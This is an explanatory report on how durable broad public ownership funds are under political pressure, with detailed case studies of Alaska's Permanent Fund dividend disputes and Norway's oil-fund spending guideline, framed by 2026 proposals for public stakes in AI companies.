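# How Durable Are Broad Public Ownership Funds Under Political Pressure?

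## What a broad public ownership fund is and how one can fail

A broad public ownership fund gives all or most residents of a country or state a claim on a pool of productive assets, such as company shares, bonds or property. Governments have built these funds from oil revenue, compulsory savings and the privatization of state industries. Some funds hold the assets in common, while others put them in people's own names. The claim is always meant to last, but while some funds have grown for decades under governments of opposing parties, others lost their money or their broad base of owners within a few years.

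The durability of public ownership funds matters in 2026 because several proposals to give the public a share of AI companies cite Alaska's and Norway's funds as precedents. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders named funds "from Norway to Alaska" as precedents for a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI has sketched a smaller version, in which each major American AI developer would put 5% of its equity into a government fund modeled on Alaska's.

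### Three forms

The arrangements differ in who holds title to the assets and who may sell them.

- In a collective fund, the state or a trust holds title for everyone, and only the fund's managers may sell. No resident has a share to sell or bequeath. Norway's oil fund is an example: the state owns it, as Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Statens pensjonsfond 2024* (2024), a committee report from the Norwegian parliament, records.
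- In a personal account, one named person has title to a balance but usually may not withdraw it before a set age. Until then a state board or private managers invest the money.
- A voucher is a certificate that citizens receive free or nearly free and can exchange for shares in state companies. The citizen has title first to the voucher and then to the shares, and may sell them unless the law imposes a lock-up, a period in which a holder may not sell.

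Citizens who own shares outright do not have to wait for a legislature to vote them a payment, but they can lose their stake by selling the shares for cash soon after receiving them. Residents with an interest in a collective fund cannot sell that interest, but they depend on the government for whatever the fund pays out.

### What it means for a fund to last

Broad public ownership is durable to the extent that the assets survive, the public keeps benefiting from them, and the claim to them stays widely shared. Any of these can fail without the others. For example, a fund can keep all its capital while its payments to residents shrink, and a privatized company can prosper long after most citizens have sold their shares in it.

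A fund can lose its assets most directly when the government spends the principal, meaning the fund's capital rather than the earnings that a government may spend. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told the Stortinget (2025) that many other countries with comparable resource income have spent too much, too fast. A government can also overspend without withdrawing money from the fund, in a less visible way that Arent Skjæveland, an official who led the finance ministry's working group on Norway's spending rule, describes in *Handlingsregelen 25 år* (2026). If a fund invests at home to create jobs, projects that failed to win money in the ordinary budget can get it from the fund instead. The fund then becomes a second state budget, with the same effect on the economy as higher public spending.

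A fund can also fail when its deposits stop. Most collective funds depend on continuing revenue, which a legislature can redirect elsewhere without touching the capital already in the fund.

The benefit is lost when a government diverts the dividend, the cash payment from a fund to each eligible person, into its own budget. Alaska's government may lawfully do this because the state's supreme court held that the use of the fund's income is subject to the normal process of appropriation and veto. The Alaska Department of Law explained that cuts to the dividend by a governor and then by the legislature were therefore constitutional. Whether such a diversion counts as a failure depends on what the government had promised. Norway's fund, for example, pays no dividend and supports the state budget by design. The Norwegian government expects it to finance about 27% of central government spending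 in 2026. Money diverted from a dividend to the budget still serves the public, but it no longer reaches every eligible person in equal amounts. It benefits people who would otherwise have paid more tax or lost a service.

Personal accounts can fail in two opposite ways. A legislature may let holders withdraw their savings early, as in Chile and Peru, usually because the holders want it to. The money sometimes meets an urgent need, but the holders lose the pension it was meant to fund. Or the state may take over the accounts, as Hungary's did, and replace each person's balance with a promise from the treasury.

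Broad ownership can be lost through concentration, in which widely held shares pass to a few owners. This can happen legally. A household short of cash may be right to sell a share it cannot value, and the likely buyers are people with money and better information, often the company's own managers.

Control can also become partisan, so that the people who run the fund answer to a party. They may buy into favoured companies or vote the fund's shares for the party's ends. Capital, benefit and breadth can all look sound for years before the harm appears, either as poor returns or when the other party wins an election and abolishes the fund because it sees it as a tool of its opponents.

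### The arithmetic of a spending rule

A government can run down a fund without voting to spend the principal, by taking out more each year than the fund earns. The amount taken out in a year is called the draw. A spending rule limits the draw, usually to a percentage of the fund's value.

Let *r* be the annual real return, the return after inflation, and *s* the annual draw as a share of the fund. If no new money comes in, the fund's real value changes by a factor of about 1 + *r* − *s* each year, or (1 + *r* − *s*)ⁿ over *n* years. With a real return of 3% and a draw of 5%, the annual factor is 0.98, so about 60% of the real value is left after 25 years (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60).

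The table compares two yearly draws from a fund that starts at 100 and earns 3% a year after inflation. The Norwegian government estimates that its oil fund earns this real return. Alaska law caps the yearly draw from the Alaska Permanent Fund at 5%, and the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), the text of the Sanders bill, would also authorize 5%. Combining Norway's estimated return with a 5% draw is an illustration, not a forecast for Alaska, whose fund holds different investments.

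| Years elapsed | Fund left at a 5% draw | Yearly payout at a 5% draw | Fund left at a 3% draw | Yearly payout at a 3% draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 82 | 4.1 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 60 | 3.0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 36 | 1.8 | 100 | 3.0 |

The shrinking fund pays more each year than the stable one for about a quarter of a century, with payments over the first 25 years totaling 99 against 75. After that, the public receives less each year. By then, the politicians who chose the higher draw will have left office, and many of the voters who benefited from it will have died.

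New deposits can hide the decline. If a fund of 100 earns a 3% real return, draws 5% a year and receives 2 a year from oil, it stays at 100, and the draw looks sustainable for as long as the oil lasts. More generally, if the yearly deposit is a constant real amount *D* and the draw rate *s* exceeds the return *r*, the fund moves towards *D* / (*s* − *r*), which here is fifty times the deposit. Once the deposits end, the fund shrinks as shown in the table.

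Uneven returns further reduce how much a fund can spend without shrinking. A gain of 23% followed by a loss of 17% averages 3% a year but leaves the fund only about 2% larger after two years, so spending 3% a year would shrink it. Norway's guideline ties spending over time to the 3% return, but the government holds that withdrawals in a normal year should be well below that level, leaving more to spend in a deep recession or after a large fall in the fund's value.

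Alaska handles the swings differently, by applying its 5% to an average of the fund's past values. In a rising market, the draw is therefore less than 5% of the fund's current value. The draw for fiscal year 2027 is about $4.0 billion, or 4.5% of the $89.3 billion the fund held at the end of April 2026. After a crash, the draw would be more than 5% of the current value, because the average would still include the higher values from before the crash.

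### The commitment problem

Writing a prudent spending rule is much easier than binding the next government to it. Skjæveland recounts that in 1983 a Norwegian government committee declined to assume that politicians would let a savings fund build up, and that finance ministry staff shared this doubt.

The difficulty is partly legal, because a legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes the conventional view among American constitutional lawyers that a legislature may not forbid the repeal of its own statutes or require a larger majority to repeal them than it needed to pass them. Ohio's legislature "permanently established" a county seat by statute, and a later legislature moved the seat. The US Supreme Court held in 1879 that it could, because every legislature has the same powers as the one before.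 By the same reasoning, an ordinary vote can undo a statute that declares a fund permanent. British law has a similar rule, based on the supremacy of Parliament.

Protection therefore depends first on the legal rank of a fund's rules, which runs from custom through statute to the constitution. A single fund can have rules of several ranks. Alaska's constitution protects the principal and requires the state to deposit at least a quarter of its mineral royalties. A statute raises the deposit to half for leases issued after 1979. The realized earnings sit in a separate account that the legislature can spend by simple majority. Rules of different ranks take different amounts of political effort to change, but a low-ranked rule can still last. Norway's spending rule began as a guideline in a white paper, and Skjæveland finds that finance ministers from five parties have followed it.

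A legislature can partly get around the rule against binding its successors through contracts and property rights. Levinson and Sachs note that American courts have sometimes enforced contracts that an earlier legislature made with private parties, and have sometimes refused, reasoning that a state cannot bargain away its sovereign powers. Personal title to an account or a share may bring similar protection, at least where the law requires a government to compensate people whose property it takes. The strength of that protection depends on the courts and on whether they treat the balance as property.

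A fund's durability also depends on who would resist a change. The US pension programme Social Security has no legal protection against repeal. Its strength is usually attributed to the large group of people it created who are ready to defend it, as Franklin Roosevelt intended when he boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules. A fund that pays everyone a dividend might gain defenders in the same way. But people defend what they receive, and a public that fights for its dividend may also fight to increase it by drawing down the principal.

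Levinson and Sachs also caution that a policy may last simply because most voters still want it, not because anything restrains them. This could be true of any surviving fund, so decades without conflict over a spending rule are weak evidence that the rule works. Better evidence comes from cases in which a majority, or a government that had one, wanted the money and either took it or failed to.

Some legal scholars object to any rule that binds later legislatures. They argue that later legislatures know more than earlier ones, that circumstances change, and that the majority that wrote the rule may have been mistaken or unrepresentative. A ban on withdrawals that held through a depression could do more harm than the spending it prevented. So a durable fund can still be a bad one, and a government that withdraws money against the fund's rules may have good reasons.

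Lastly, protection depends on how easily someone can reach the assets. A domestic fund full of cash is an easy target for any minister with a project to finance. Norway's fund is harder to reach because it invests abroad and the central bank chooses the individual investments independently of the finance ministry. For personal accounts, protection depends on how hard it is for holders to get the legislature to vote to let them withdraw. A share that its owner may sell freely has almost no such protection, since a buyer needs only the owner's consent and enough cash.

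## How Alaska kept the fund's capital and cut the dividend

Alaska's constitution bars the legislature from spending most of the Alaska Permanent Fund. Almost everything else about the fund, including whether residents receive a dividend, depends on statutes and yearly budget votes. When oil revenue collapsed after 2014, the legislature left the protected capital alone and stopped paying the full dividend set by state law. The fund ended the 2026 fiscal year at $91.9 billion (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). A few months later, each eligible resident received $1,200, less than a third of what the legal formula would have paid.

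### A protected account and a spendable one

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for leases at Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast, and the legislature spent the money within a few years. To save part of the next windfall in a permanent fund, the state had to amend its constitution, which forbids dedicating revenue to a particular purpose. Voters approved the amendment by about two to one in November 1976, months before oil began to flow through the trans-Alaska pipeline.

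The amendment has two sentences. The first requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and related lease payments into the fund, and allows the principal to be used only for income-producing investments. Under the second, the earnings "shall be deposited in the general fund", the state's main spending account, "unless otherwise provided by law". The amendment therefore protects the principal but lets later legislatures decide how to use the earnings.

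The legislature responded by creating the Earnings Reserve Account, which it can spend by a simple majority vote. The account receives interest, rent, company dividends and profits from investments the fund has sold. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state agency that manages the fund, invests the reserve and the principal together and credits each with its share of the gains on investments not yet sold. At the end of 2025, according to the corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), the principal was $73.8 billion and the reserve $12.5 billion, so the constitution protected about 86% of the total.

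Because realized earnings leave the principal, inflation would slowly erode it. State law therefore calls for a yearly transfer from the reserve back to the principal, known as inflation proofing, but the transfer happens only if the legislature votes for it. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Fund*, legislatures have moved $27.6 billion this way since the fund began, plus $8.3 billion in special deposits. Together these make up about 60% of all deposits into the principal, far more than royalties. Each time, a simple majority could have spent the money, but legislators moved it into the principal, where they could not spend it. The constitution kept the principal intact, but it did not require these transfers, which are a large part of why the principal grew.

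### Equal payments under a statutory formula

Jay Hammond, Alaska's Republican governor from 1974 to 1982, came up with the idea of paying dividends. His first version, enacted in 1980, was to pay each adult $50 for every year lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959, so a newcomer would get $50 and a resident since statehood $1,050. Ron and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the scheme by eight votes to one for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Alaska had argued that larger payments for longer residence would encourage people to stay, give them an interest in prudent management of the fund, and recognize their past contributions to the state. The court found that paying people for years they had already lived there did not advance the first two aims. It held that the third was not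 a legitimate purpose, because a state could use the same reasoning to ration other benefits by length of residence.

The legislature had prepared a fallback, and in 1982 Alaska paid $1,000 to every eligible resident, including children. The payments were thus equal because of a federal court ruling. Eligibility has remained broad. Nearly 600,000 people qualified in 2026, according to a notice from the governor's office republished as *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). That is about four in five residents.

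After the first payment, a formula in ordinary statute set the amount. The state adds up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years, takes 21% of the total, and assigns half of that to dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion, 21% of that would be $4.2 billion, and $2.1 billion would go to dividends. After some deductions, the state divides the money equally among eligible residents. Every year through 2015, the legislature appropriated the amount the formula produced.

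Alaska's constitution did not require the state to pay a dividend. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Anthony* (1991), a case about a law that denied dividends to imprisoned felons, that the constitutional provision "does not entitle each resident of the state to a dividend" (quoted in a 2026 Must Read Alaska column that disputes the ruling). The lack of a constitutional guarantee hardly mattered for more than three decades, because no governor or legislature tried to pay less than the formula.

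Politicians had some reason to fear voters. In 1999, after oil had fallen to around $10 a barrel, the legislature held an advisory vote on whether to use part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. About 83% of voters said no, even though the ballot question specified that the state would first pay dividends and protect the fund against inflation.

### How the formula gave way

The price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016. Alaska had repealed its income tax in 1980, had no statewide sales tax, and had drawn about 90 percent of its discretionary revenue from oil. The state soon faced yearly deficits of more than $3 billion. At first, the legislature covered them from two other savings accounts, which shrank from roughly $16 billion in 2013 to less than $3 billion in 2018.

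In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, an independent, proposed paying for part of the budget with a regular draw on the fund and reducing the dividend. The state Senate passed a version of his plan, but the House did not. That June he vetoed about half the money the legislature had appropriated for dividends, which cut the payment from about $2,052 to $1,022. The vetoed money stayed in the Earnings Reserve Account, and the legislature did not override the veto.

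Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, sued along with two former Republican senators. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" in the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to dedicate the fund's income to dividends permanently, and that the dividend statute had done so. If so, the state would have to transfer the money every year without an appropriation, and the governor would have nothing to veto.

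The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). It held that the amendment exempted deposits into the fund from the ban on dedicated revenue, but not the fund's income. The dividend statute could therefore specify how much to appropriate but could not require the legislature to appropriate it. From then on, the dividend had to compete for money each year with schools, prisons and every other state program.

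In 2017 the legislature itself set the dividend below the formula amount. In 2018 it passed a law allowing the state to draw a set percentage of the fund's value each year, 5.25% for the first three years and 5% after that. For fiscal year 2027, the draw is $4.0 billion, which is 5% of the fund's average value of $79.9 billion at the end of fiscal years 2021 to 2025. The average leaves out the most recent year, so legislators know the figure well before they write the budget.

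The 2018 law did not divide the draw between dividends and government services because lawmakers could not agree on a split. It left the 1982 dividend formula in place alongside the new spending rule. Paying the formula in full would now take most of the draw. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, calculates in *The fiscal amendment* (2026) that splitting the draw equally would produce dividends about 29% lower on average than the formula would from fiscal year 2028 to 2036. By that estimate, the formula would take about 70% of the draw.

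Alaska can obey both its legal limit on withdrawals from the fund and its statutory dividend formula only if it cuts services deeply or finds revenue elsewhere. Its legislatures have kept to the withdrawal limit and disregarded the dividend formula.

| Year | Dividend per person | How the state arrived at the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | Statutory formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto of about half the appropriation |
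| 2017 | $1,100 | Legislature's choice |
| 2018 | $1,600 | Legislature's choice, in the first year of the percentage draw |
| 2019 | $1,606 | Legislature's choice |
| 2020 | $992 | Legislature's choice |
| 2021 | $1,114 | Legislature's choice, after the governor vetoed $525 as too low |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Half of the draw, plus $662 of energy relief |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Legislature's choice |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Legislature's choice, including about $298 of energy relief |
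| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature's choice |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Legislature's choice, including $200 of energy relief |

The high 2022 payment came in an election year, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised oil prices. The 2025 dividend was the same dollar amount as the first dividend in 1982 but bought only about a third as much.

### The 2026 budget

Governor Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, proposed a fiscal year 2027 budget that followed the statutory dividend formula, which would have paid roughly $3,800 per person. The House passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend. The final bill included a $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy relief payment, which the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) reports together as $1,200.

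The draw was $4.0 billion in all three versions. Assuming 600,000 recipients, the payments would have used the following shares of it:

| Version | Payment per person | Approximate total | Equivalent share of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's proposal | $3,800 | $2.3 billion | 57% |
| House budget | $1,500 | $0.9 billion | 23% |
| Amount paid | $1,200 | $0.7 billion | 18% |

In his campaign document *Tom's Full Fiscal Plan*, Tom Begich, a Democratic candidate for governor, put the cost of the statutory dividend slightly higher, at $2.4 billion, and argued that the state could not pay it "without gutting education, public safety, and essential services". The governor's proposal would have cost about $1.6 billion more than the final payment, and the state would have had to cover the difference by cutting services, raising taxes or spending savings.

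Higher oil prices brought some relief during the year. Dunleavy signed the budget in June after a temporary price rise caused by events in the Persian Gulf, according to Alaska Native News' *Governor Dunleavy Signs FY 2027 Budget with Expanded Support for School Infrastructure* (2026). The state later estimated the extra revenue at nearly $600 million, of which schools were to receive $115 million (Smith, 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*). If the legislature had spent the full $600 million on dividends, each would have increased by only about $1,000.

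A smaller dividend takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. A family of four received $10,400 less than under the governor's proposal, whatever its income, and that could be a large part of a poor household's income for the year. Keithley argues that the diverted dividends work as a hidden subsidy to high earners, nonresidents and oil companies, who would otherwise pay more tax. This is a fair account if the alternative is an income tax. But if the alternative is closing schools or cutting medical care, poorer families may lose more from the cuts than they would gain from the dividend.

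### The argument that a dividend creates defenders

Hammond wanted the dividend partly to protect the fund. He expected politicians and interest groups to always have projects to finance, with each group pressing hard for its own while the cost was spread thinly over everyone. A large pool of public money with no particular claimants would be easy to spend. But if every resident received a yearly payment from the pool, any raid on it would shrink their checks and give several hundred thousand people a reason to object.

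Scott Goldsmith, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage who studied the dividend for many years, also regarded this constituency as one of the program's main effects. The formula based the payment on five years of earnings, which gave residents more reason to care how well the fund was invested and whether its capital was still there to produce income. Hammond also came to regret the repeal of the income tax, since people who pay no state tax have less reason to question what the state spends. After the repeal, the dividend was most Alaskans' only direct financial link to the state's budget.

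The fate of Alaska's other savings supports the argument. After 2014 the state drained two accounts, the larger of which was the Constitutional Budget Reserve. In most circumstances the legislature needs three-quarters of each house to spend from that reserve, but it needed only a simple majority to spend the permanent fund's earnings, held in the Earnings Reserve Account. Yet legislators spent most of the budget reserve, which paid no dividend, before they used the fund's earnings to finance the government. The 1999 vote suggests why. Outside the state, the fund is usually compared with Alberta's oil fund, which dates from the same year and pays no regular dividend.

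Since 2016, eleven dividends in a row have departed from the formula, under two governors, Walker and Dunleavy. Dunleavy won the 2018 election on a promise to pay the full amount and to repay what residents had lost. The legislature never agreed, and voters re-elected him in 2022 anyway. The dividend's defenders seem to have delayed the use of the fund's earnings for years but been unable to protect the dividend once the state's other savings ran low.

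Evidence of public support for the dividend is mixed. In a 2017 survey for the Economic Security Project, an American group that promotes cash payments, nearly two-thirds of Alaskans preferred a state income tax to losing the dividend. In 2022, about 70% of voters rejected a constitutional convention, which some supporters hoped would guarantee the dividend. That vote is weak evidence of opinion on the dividend, because many opponents feared what else a convention might change.

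Few candidates have been willing to run against the dividend. In June 2026 Walker, in an unsuccessful campaign to return as governor, proposed ending the program with a final payment of $10,000 per person (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). Paying 600,000 people would cost about $6 billion. By August, the headline of *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances* (Stone, 2026) listed paying a dividend among his aims.

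### Whether the dividend invites overdrawing

Critics of Hammond's argument point out that residents defend the payment, not necessarily the fund. A voter who expects to leave Alaska in five years gains from a larger dividend now, even if it shrinks the fund later. Candidates therefore have a reason to offer one. Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, complains that politicians promise bigger dividends every election year.

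In December 2020, Dunleavy proposed taking about $3 billion more from the reserve than the spending rule allowed, mostly to pay residents around $5,000 each in two installments. The legislature refused, but it could have approved the draw by a simple majority because the limit is an ordinary statute, like the dividend formula the legislature was disregarding.

The limit may have held partly because both sides gain from it. Supporters of public services and supporters of dividends each want to keep the other from exhausting the reserve. Also, no crash has been severe enough to make the limit painful. Eight years of compliance, through mostly good markets, are encouraging but do not show what a legislature would do in a long slump.

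Even a draw within the limit may be too large. The fund aims to earn 5% a year above inflation, enough to cover the draw. Over the ten years to December 2025 it returned 9.02% a year against a target of 8.20%, but over the last five of those years, when inflation was higher, it returned 7.92% against 9.47%. In February 2026 the trustees discussed their consultant Callan's analysis of draws of 4.5%, 5% and 6%. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Marks 50 Years of the Fund and Reviews Asset Allocation* (2026), Callan found that a lower rate would support higher payments after little more than a decade. The trustees left the choice of rate to the legislature.

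### How the reserve could run dry

The two accounts create a second risk. The state calculates the draw from the value of the whole fund, but it can take the money only from the Earnings Reserve Account. If that account held less than $4 billion, the fund could be unable to pay a $4 billion draw even though it is worth more than $80 billion in total.

The reserve held $12.5 billion at the end of 2025. The state had already committed $4.0 billion of that to the next draw, and another $2.5 billion was gains on investments that the fund had not yet sold, which left $6.0 billion. In July 2026, the corporation expected to need $4.1 billion for the following year's draw and $1.5 billion for inflation proofing, a total of $5.6 billion.

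Suppose that markets then fell and the fund realized only $2.5 billion a year, while the yearly need stayed at $5.6 billion. The reserve would drop from $6.0 billion to $2.9 billion after one year. In the second year it would have $5.4 billion, $0.2 billion less than it needed. The legislature could skip inflation proofing, but a $4.1 billion draw would leave $1.3 billion, and the reserve would fall short again in the third year. The averaging rule would make this worse by keeping the draw high after markets fell.

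The fund's managers could refill the reserve by selling investments that had risen in value, since the profits would count as realized earnings. The corporation says that it invests for long-term returns and does not target realized gains. Selling assets to meet a budget deadline would also let state politics influence the portfolio. In the end, the reserve did not run short in 2026. The fund returned 12.42% in the fiscal year, according to Alaska News.

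A shortfall would hit the whole state budget, because the draw supplies about two-thirds of Alaska's unrestricted general revenue. The trustees therefore want a constitutional amendment that would merge the accounts into a single endowment with a limit on the yearly draw. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *49 Forward* (2025) argues that this would guarantee a reliable draw and extend constitutional protection to 95% of the fund. The amendment would also end the legislature's power to spend the entire reserve by simple majority. The trustees' chair, Jason Brune, stressed the risk of such spending in a statement in Alldredge's *APFC Release the 2025 Annual Report*.

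Keithley objects that a merger would weaken the protection of the principal. At present, if the earnings run out, the draw has to stop. With one account, the state could keep withdrawing 5% a year through a long period of poor returns, using money that the constitution now forbids it to touch. A merger would replace the ban on spending the principal with a limit on how quickly the state could spend it, and would write that limit into the constitution. This would protect the fund better against a legislature that empties the reserve, but less well against a draw set too high for decades.

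The trustees' plan would leave the size of the dividend to the legislature. Dunleavy proposed to set it in the constitution. His amendment, the Alaska Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 23* (2026), would have merged the accounts, capped the draw at 5%, and sent half of each draw to residents without an appropriation. It made exceptions to the clauses on dedicated revenue and appropriations, under which the plaintiffs in *Wielechowski* had lost. The legislature would have had to pay a dollar in dividends for every dollar it took from the fund for services.

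Similar plans had failed before. In 2021 Dunleavy and a bipartisan group of legislators backed an amendment that would have put the dividend in the constitution and changed how the state manages the fund. Lawmakers had already failed for several years to restructure the fund's management, according to Alaska Public Media's *New proposal from Gov. Dunleavy would put PFD in Constitution* (2021). Later that year, a bipartisan working group of eight legislators agreed on a package that included a protected fund, a constitutional guarantee for the dividend and a tighter spending limit. Its members insisted that the parts belonged together, but the legislature did not enact such a package. The two accounts were still separate in December 2026.

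### The government elected in 2026

Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, one of the leaders of that working group, won the governorship in November 2026, the first Democrat to do so in decades (Scripps News, *Democratic gains expand as Alaska elects first Democratic governor in decades*, 2026). He supports the dividend but does not promise the statutory amount. In an August interview with Alaska Public Media, *Why Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins thinks he can win the Alaska governor's race* (2026), he called dividends of $1,000 to $2,000 "a good starting place" and said that anyone who wanted more would have to find the revenue. Paying that amount to 600,000 recipients would take 15% to 30% of the current draw.

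Kreiss-Tomkins would replace the 1982 formula with a share of the yearly draw. He argues that the old formula suited a fund of bonds, which paid steady income, but produces erratic results now that the fund holds shares and private companies. He also wants a constitutional limit on withdrawals, which he proposed as a legislator. According to Keithley, he has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a wider compromise that included new revenue.

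He will work with a legislature run by bipartisan coalitions. The House coalition kept its majority (Luchs, 2026, *The bipartisan governing coalition maintained control of the Alaska House of Representatives*) and was expected to hold at least 23 of the 40 seats (Smith, 2026, *Incoming Alaska House majority coalition names House speaker, leadership positions*). Three Republicans left the Senate coalition, reducing it to 11 of 20 seats, the smallest possible majority (Brooks, 2026, *Alaska Senate’s coalition majority shrinks to bare minimum as three Republicans leave*).

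These majorities can set a dividend but are too small to amend the constitution. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house and then the approval of the voters, according to Alaska News' *Kreiss-Tomkins promises school funding and a real retirement for teachers* (2026). That means 27 votes in the House and 14 in the Senate, so the governor would need at least three senators from outside the coalition even if the whole coalition agreed. The next general election is in November 2028. Until then, the dividend will remain a yearly appropriation, and a simple majority will still be able to spend from the reserve.

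## How Norway's parties agreed to limit what they spend

Norway's constitution does not protect any of the country's oil fund. A simple majority in parliament, the Storting, could spend as much of the fund as it wanted by passing a larger budget. Yet since 2001, governments of the left and the right have followed a guideline that ties spending from the fund to its expected return, and the fund has kept growing. In October 2026 it was worth almost 23 trillion Norwegian kroner (NOK), about NOK 4 million per resident, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku* (2026).

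### How money enters and leaves the fund

The fund's official name is the Government Pension Fund Global. The state pays into it all of its net cash flow from oil and gas. This is the taxes on oil companies plus income from the state's own stakes in the industry, minus what the state spends on petroleum activities. The first transfer took place in 1996, as Norway's central bank governor said in a speech to parliament (Bache, 2026, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*).

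Money leaves the fund only when the Storting votes to transfer it to the state budget, where it covers the gap between spending and non-oil revenue. In its 2026 budget proposal, the government expected to deposit NOK 521 billion and withdraw NOK 452 billion, a net deposit of NOK 69 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. A ministry that wants oil money has to compete for it with all other public spending in the ordinary budget.

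The fund invests only abroad, so no minister can use it to rescue a Norwegian company or favor a region. A separate fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway, holds Norwegian and other Nordic assets. It was worth NOK 417 billion at the end of 2025, about 2% of the global fund's value.

The Storting endorses the main decisions about risk, and the finance ministry turns them into a mandate for the central bank, Norges Bank. The mandate sets a benchmark of 70% shares and 30% bonds, spread across world markets. Norges Bank may deviate from it within limits, and it picks investments and votes the fund's shares without instructions from the ministry. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), about 97% of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the benchmark. Politicians therefore made the decisions that most affected the fund's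 growth, but they made them in advance and for the whole portfolio.

Residents benefit from the fund through public services and lower taxes. Despite its name, no Norwegian has a pension account in it, and it pays no dividend like Alaska's.

### What the guideline limits

Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg's first government introduced the guideline in 2001. It limited spending over time to the fund's expected real return, which the government estimated at 4% a year. In 2017 a coalition of the Conservatives and the right-wing Progress Party lowered the estimate to 3%, starting with the 2018 budget, because it expected lower returns. Spending was already close to 3% of the fund, so the new limit required no large cuts.

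The words "over time" make 3% a long-run average, not a yearly ceiling. After a sharp change in the fund's value, a government should adjust its spending over several years. The finance ministry has estimated that spending 2.7% in normal times would leave enough room to spend more in bad years and still average 3%.

The guideline applies to the structural non-oil deficit, which is the budget deficit without petroleum income, adjusted for the business cycle and for unusual items. Without the adjustment, a boom would raise tax revenue, shrink the deficit and make a government look thrifty when it had only been lucky. The adjustment was unusually large in the 2026 proposal:

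| Step in the calculation | NOK billion |
|---|---|
| Non-oil deficit, equal to the cash transfer from the fund | 452.2 |
| Interest and central bank transfers, deviation from trend | + 19.4 |
| Special accounting items | + 94.2 |
| Taxes and unemployment benefits, deviation from trend | + 13.6 |
| Structural non-oil deficit | 579.4 |

Most of the special accounting items came from a change in how employers pay in withheld tax, which brought revenue forward into early 2026. Without the adjustment for these items, fund spending would have looked like about 2.4% of the fund instead of 2.8%. The adjustment made the test stricter in this case, but it also means that the parties are arguing over an estimate that the finance ministry may revise later.

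Other one-off income can still make a budget look tighter than it is. In February 2026, Norway's advisory council on fiscal policy pointed out that that year's budget relied on such income, including more than NOK 5 billion from reversing loss reserves, according to MojaNorwegia's *Experts Criticize Norway's Budget. They Calculate How to Save 40 Billion Kroner* (2026).

The guideline has very little legal force. It rests on a white paper, not a statute, so no court can strike down a budget for breaking it. The law on the fund does permit withdrawals only as transfers to the budget, which makes it hard for politicians to spend the money out of public view, but only their own agreement limits how much they spend.

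### Years above the limit

Governments exceeded the 4% guideline almost as soon as they had adopted it. Share prices fell in 2001 and 2002, leaving the fund smaller than forecast, and spending stayed above 4% of the fund for several years. High oil prices then enlarged the fund so quickly that spending was below 4% by 2006, even though the amount spent had not fallen.

In 2008 the fund lost 23% on its investments. The next year a coalition led by Stoltenberg, with a finance minister from the Socialist Left Party, increased spending to fight the recession. Spending again exceeded 4% of the fund's value, which the guideline allowed. The politicians left the investment strategy in place, and Norges Bank kept buying shares while prices were low. The fund recovered most of its losses in 2009, and spending soon fell back below 4%.

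The third breach came in 2020, when a government led by the Conservatives spent well over 3% of the fund on emergency support during the pandemic. Oil revenue collapsed at the same time, and the state took roughly NOK 300 billion more out of the fund than it paid in. By 2022 spending was below 3% again.

In all three episodes, spending came back within the limit in large part because the fund grew. After the pandemic, the government also ended temporary support, which is easier than closing hospitals or cutting pensions. Norway has not yet gone through a long slump in which it could return to 3% only by cutting permanent programs.

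### Spending that grows with the fund

Norwegian spending has been stable in recent years as a share of the fund, but it has grown fast as a share of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas production and international shipping. The figures for 2024, 2025 and the 2026 proposal in this table come from the autumn 2025 budget documents, and the later 2026 figures come from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026).

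| Budget | Fund spending, NOK billion | Share of the fund | Share of mainland trend GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 410.3 | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| 2025 | 534.2 | 2.7% | 12.6% |
| 2026, proposed | 579.4 | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| 2026, adopted | 584.0 | 2.8% | 13.2% |
| 2026, revised in May | 579.0 | 2.7% | 12.6% |

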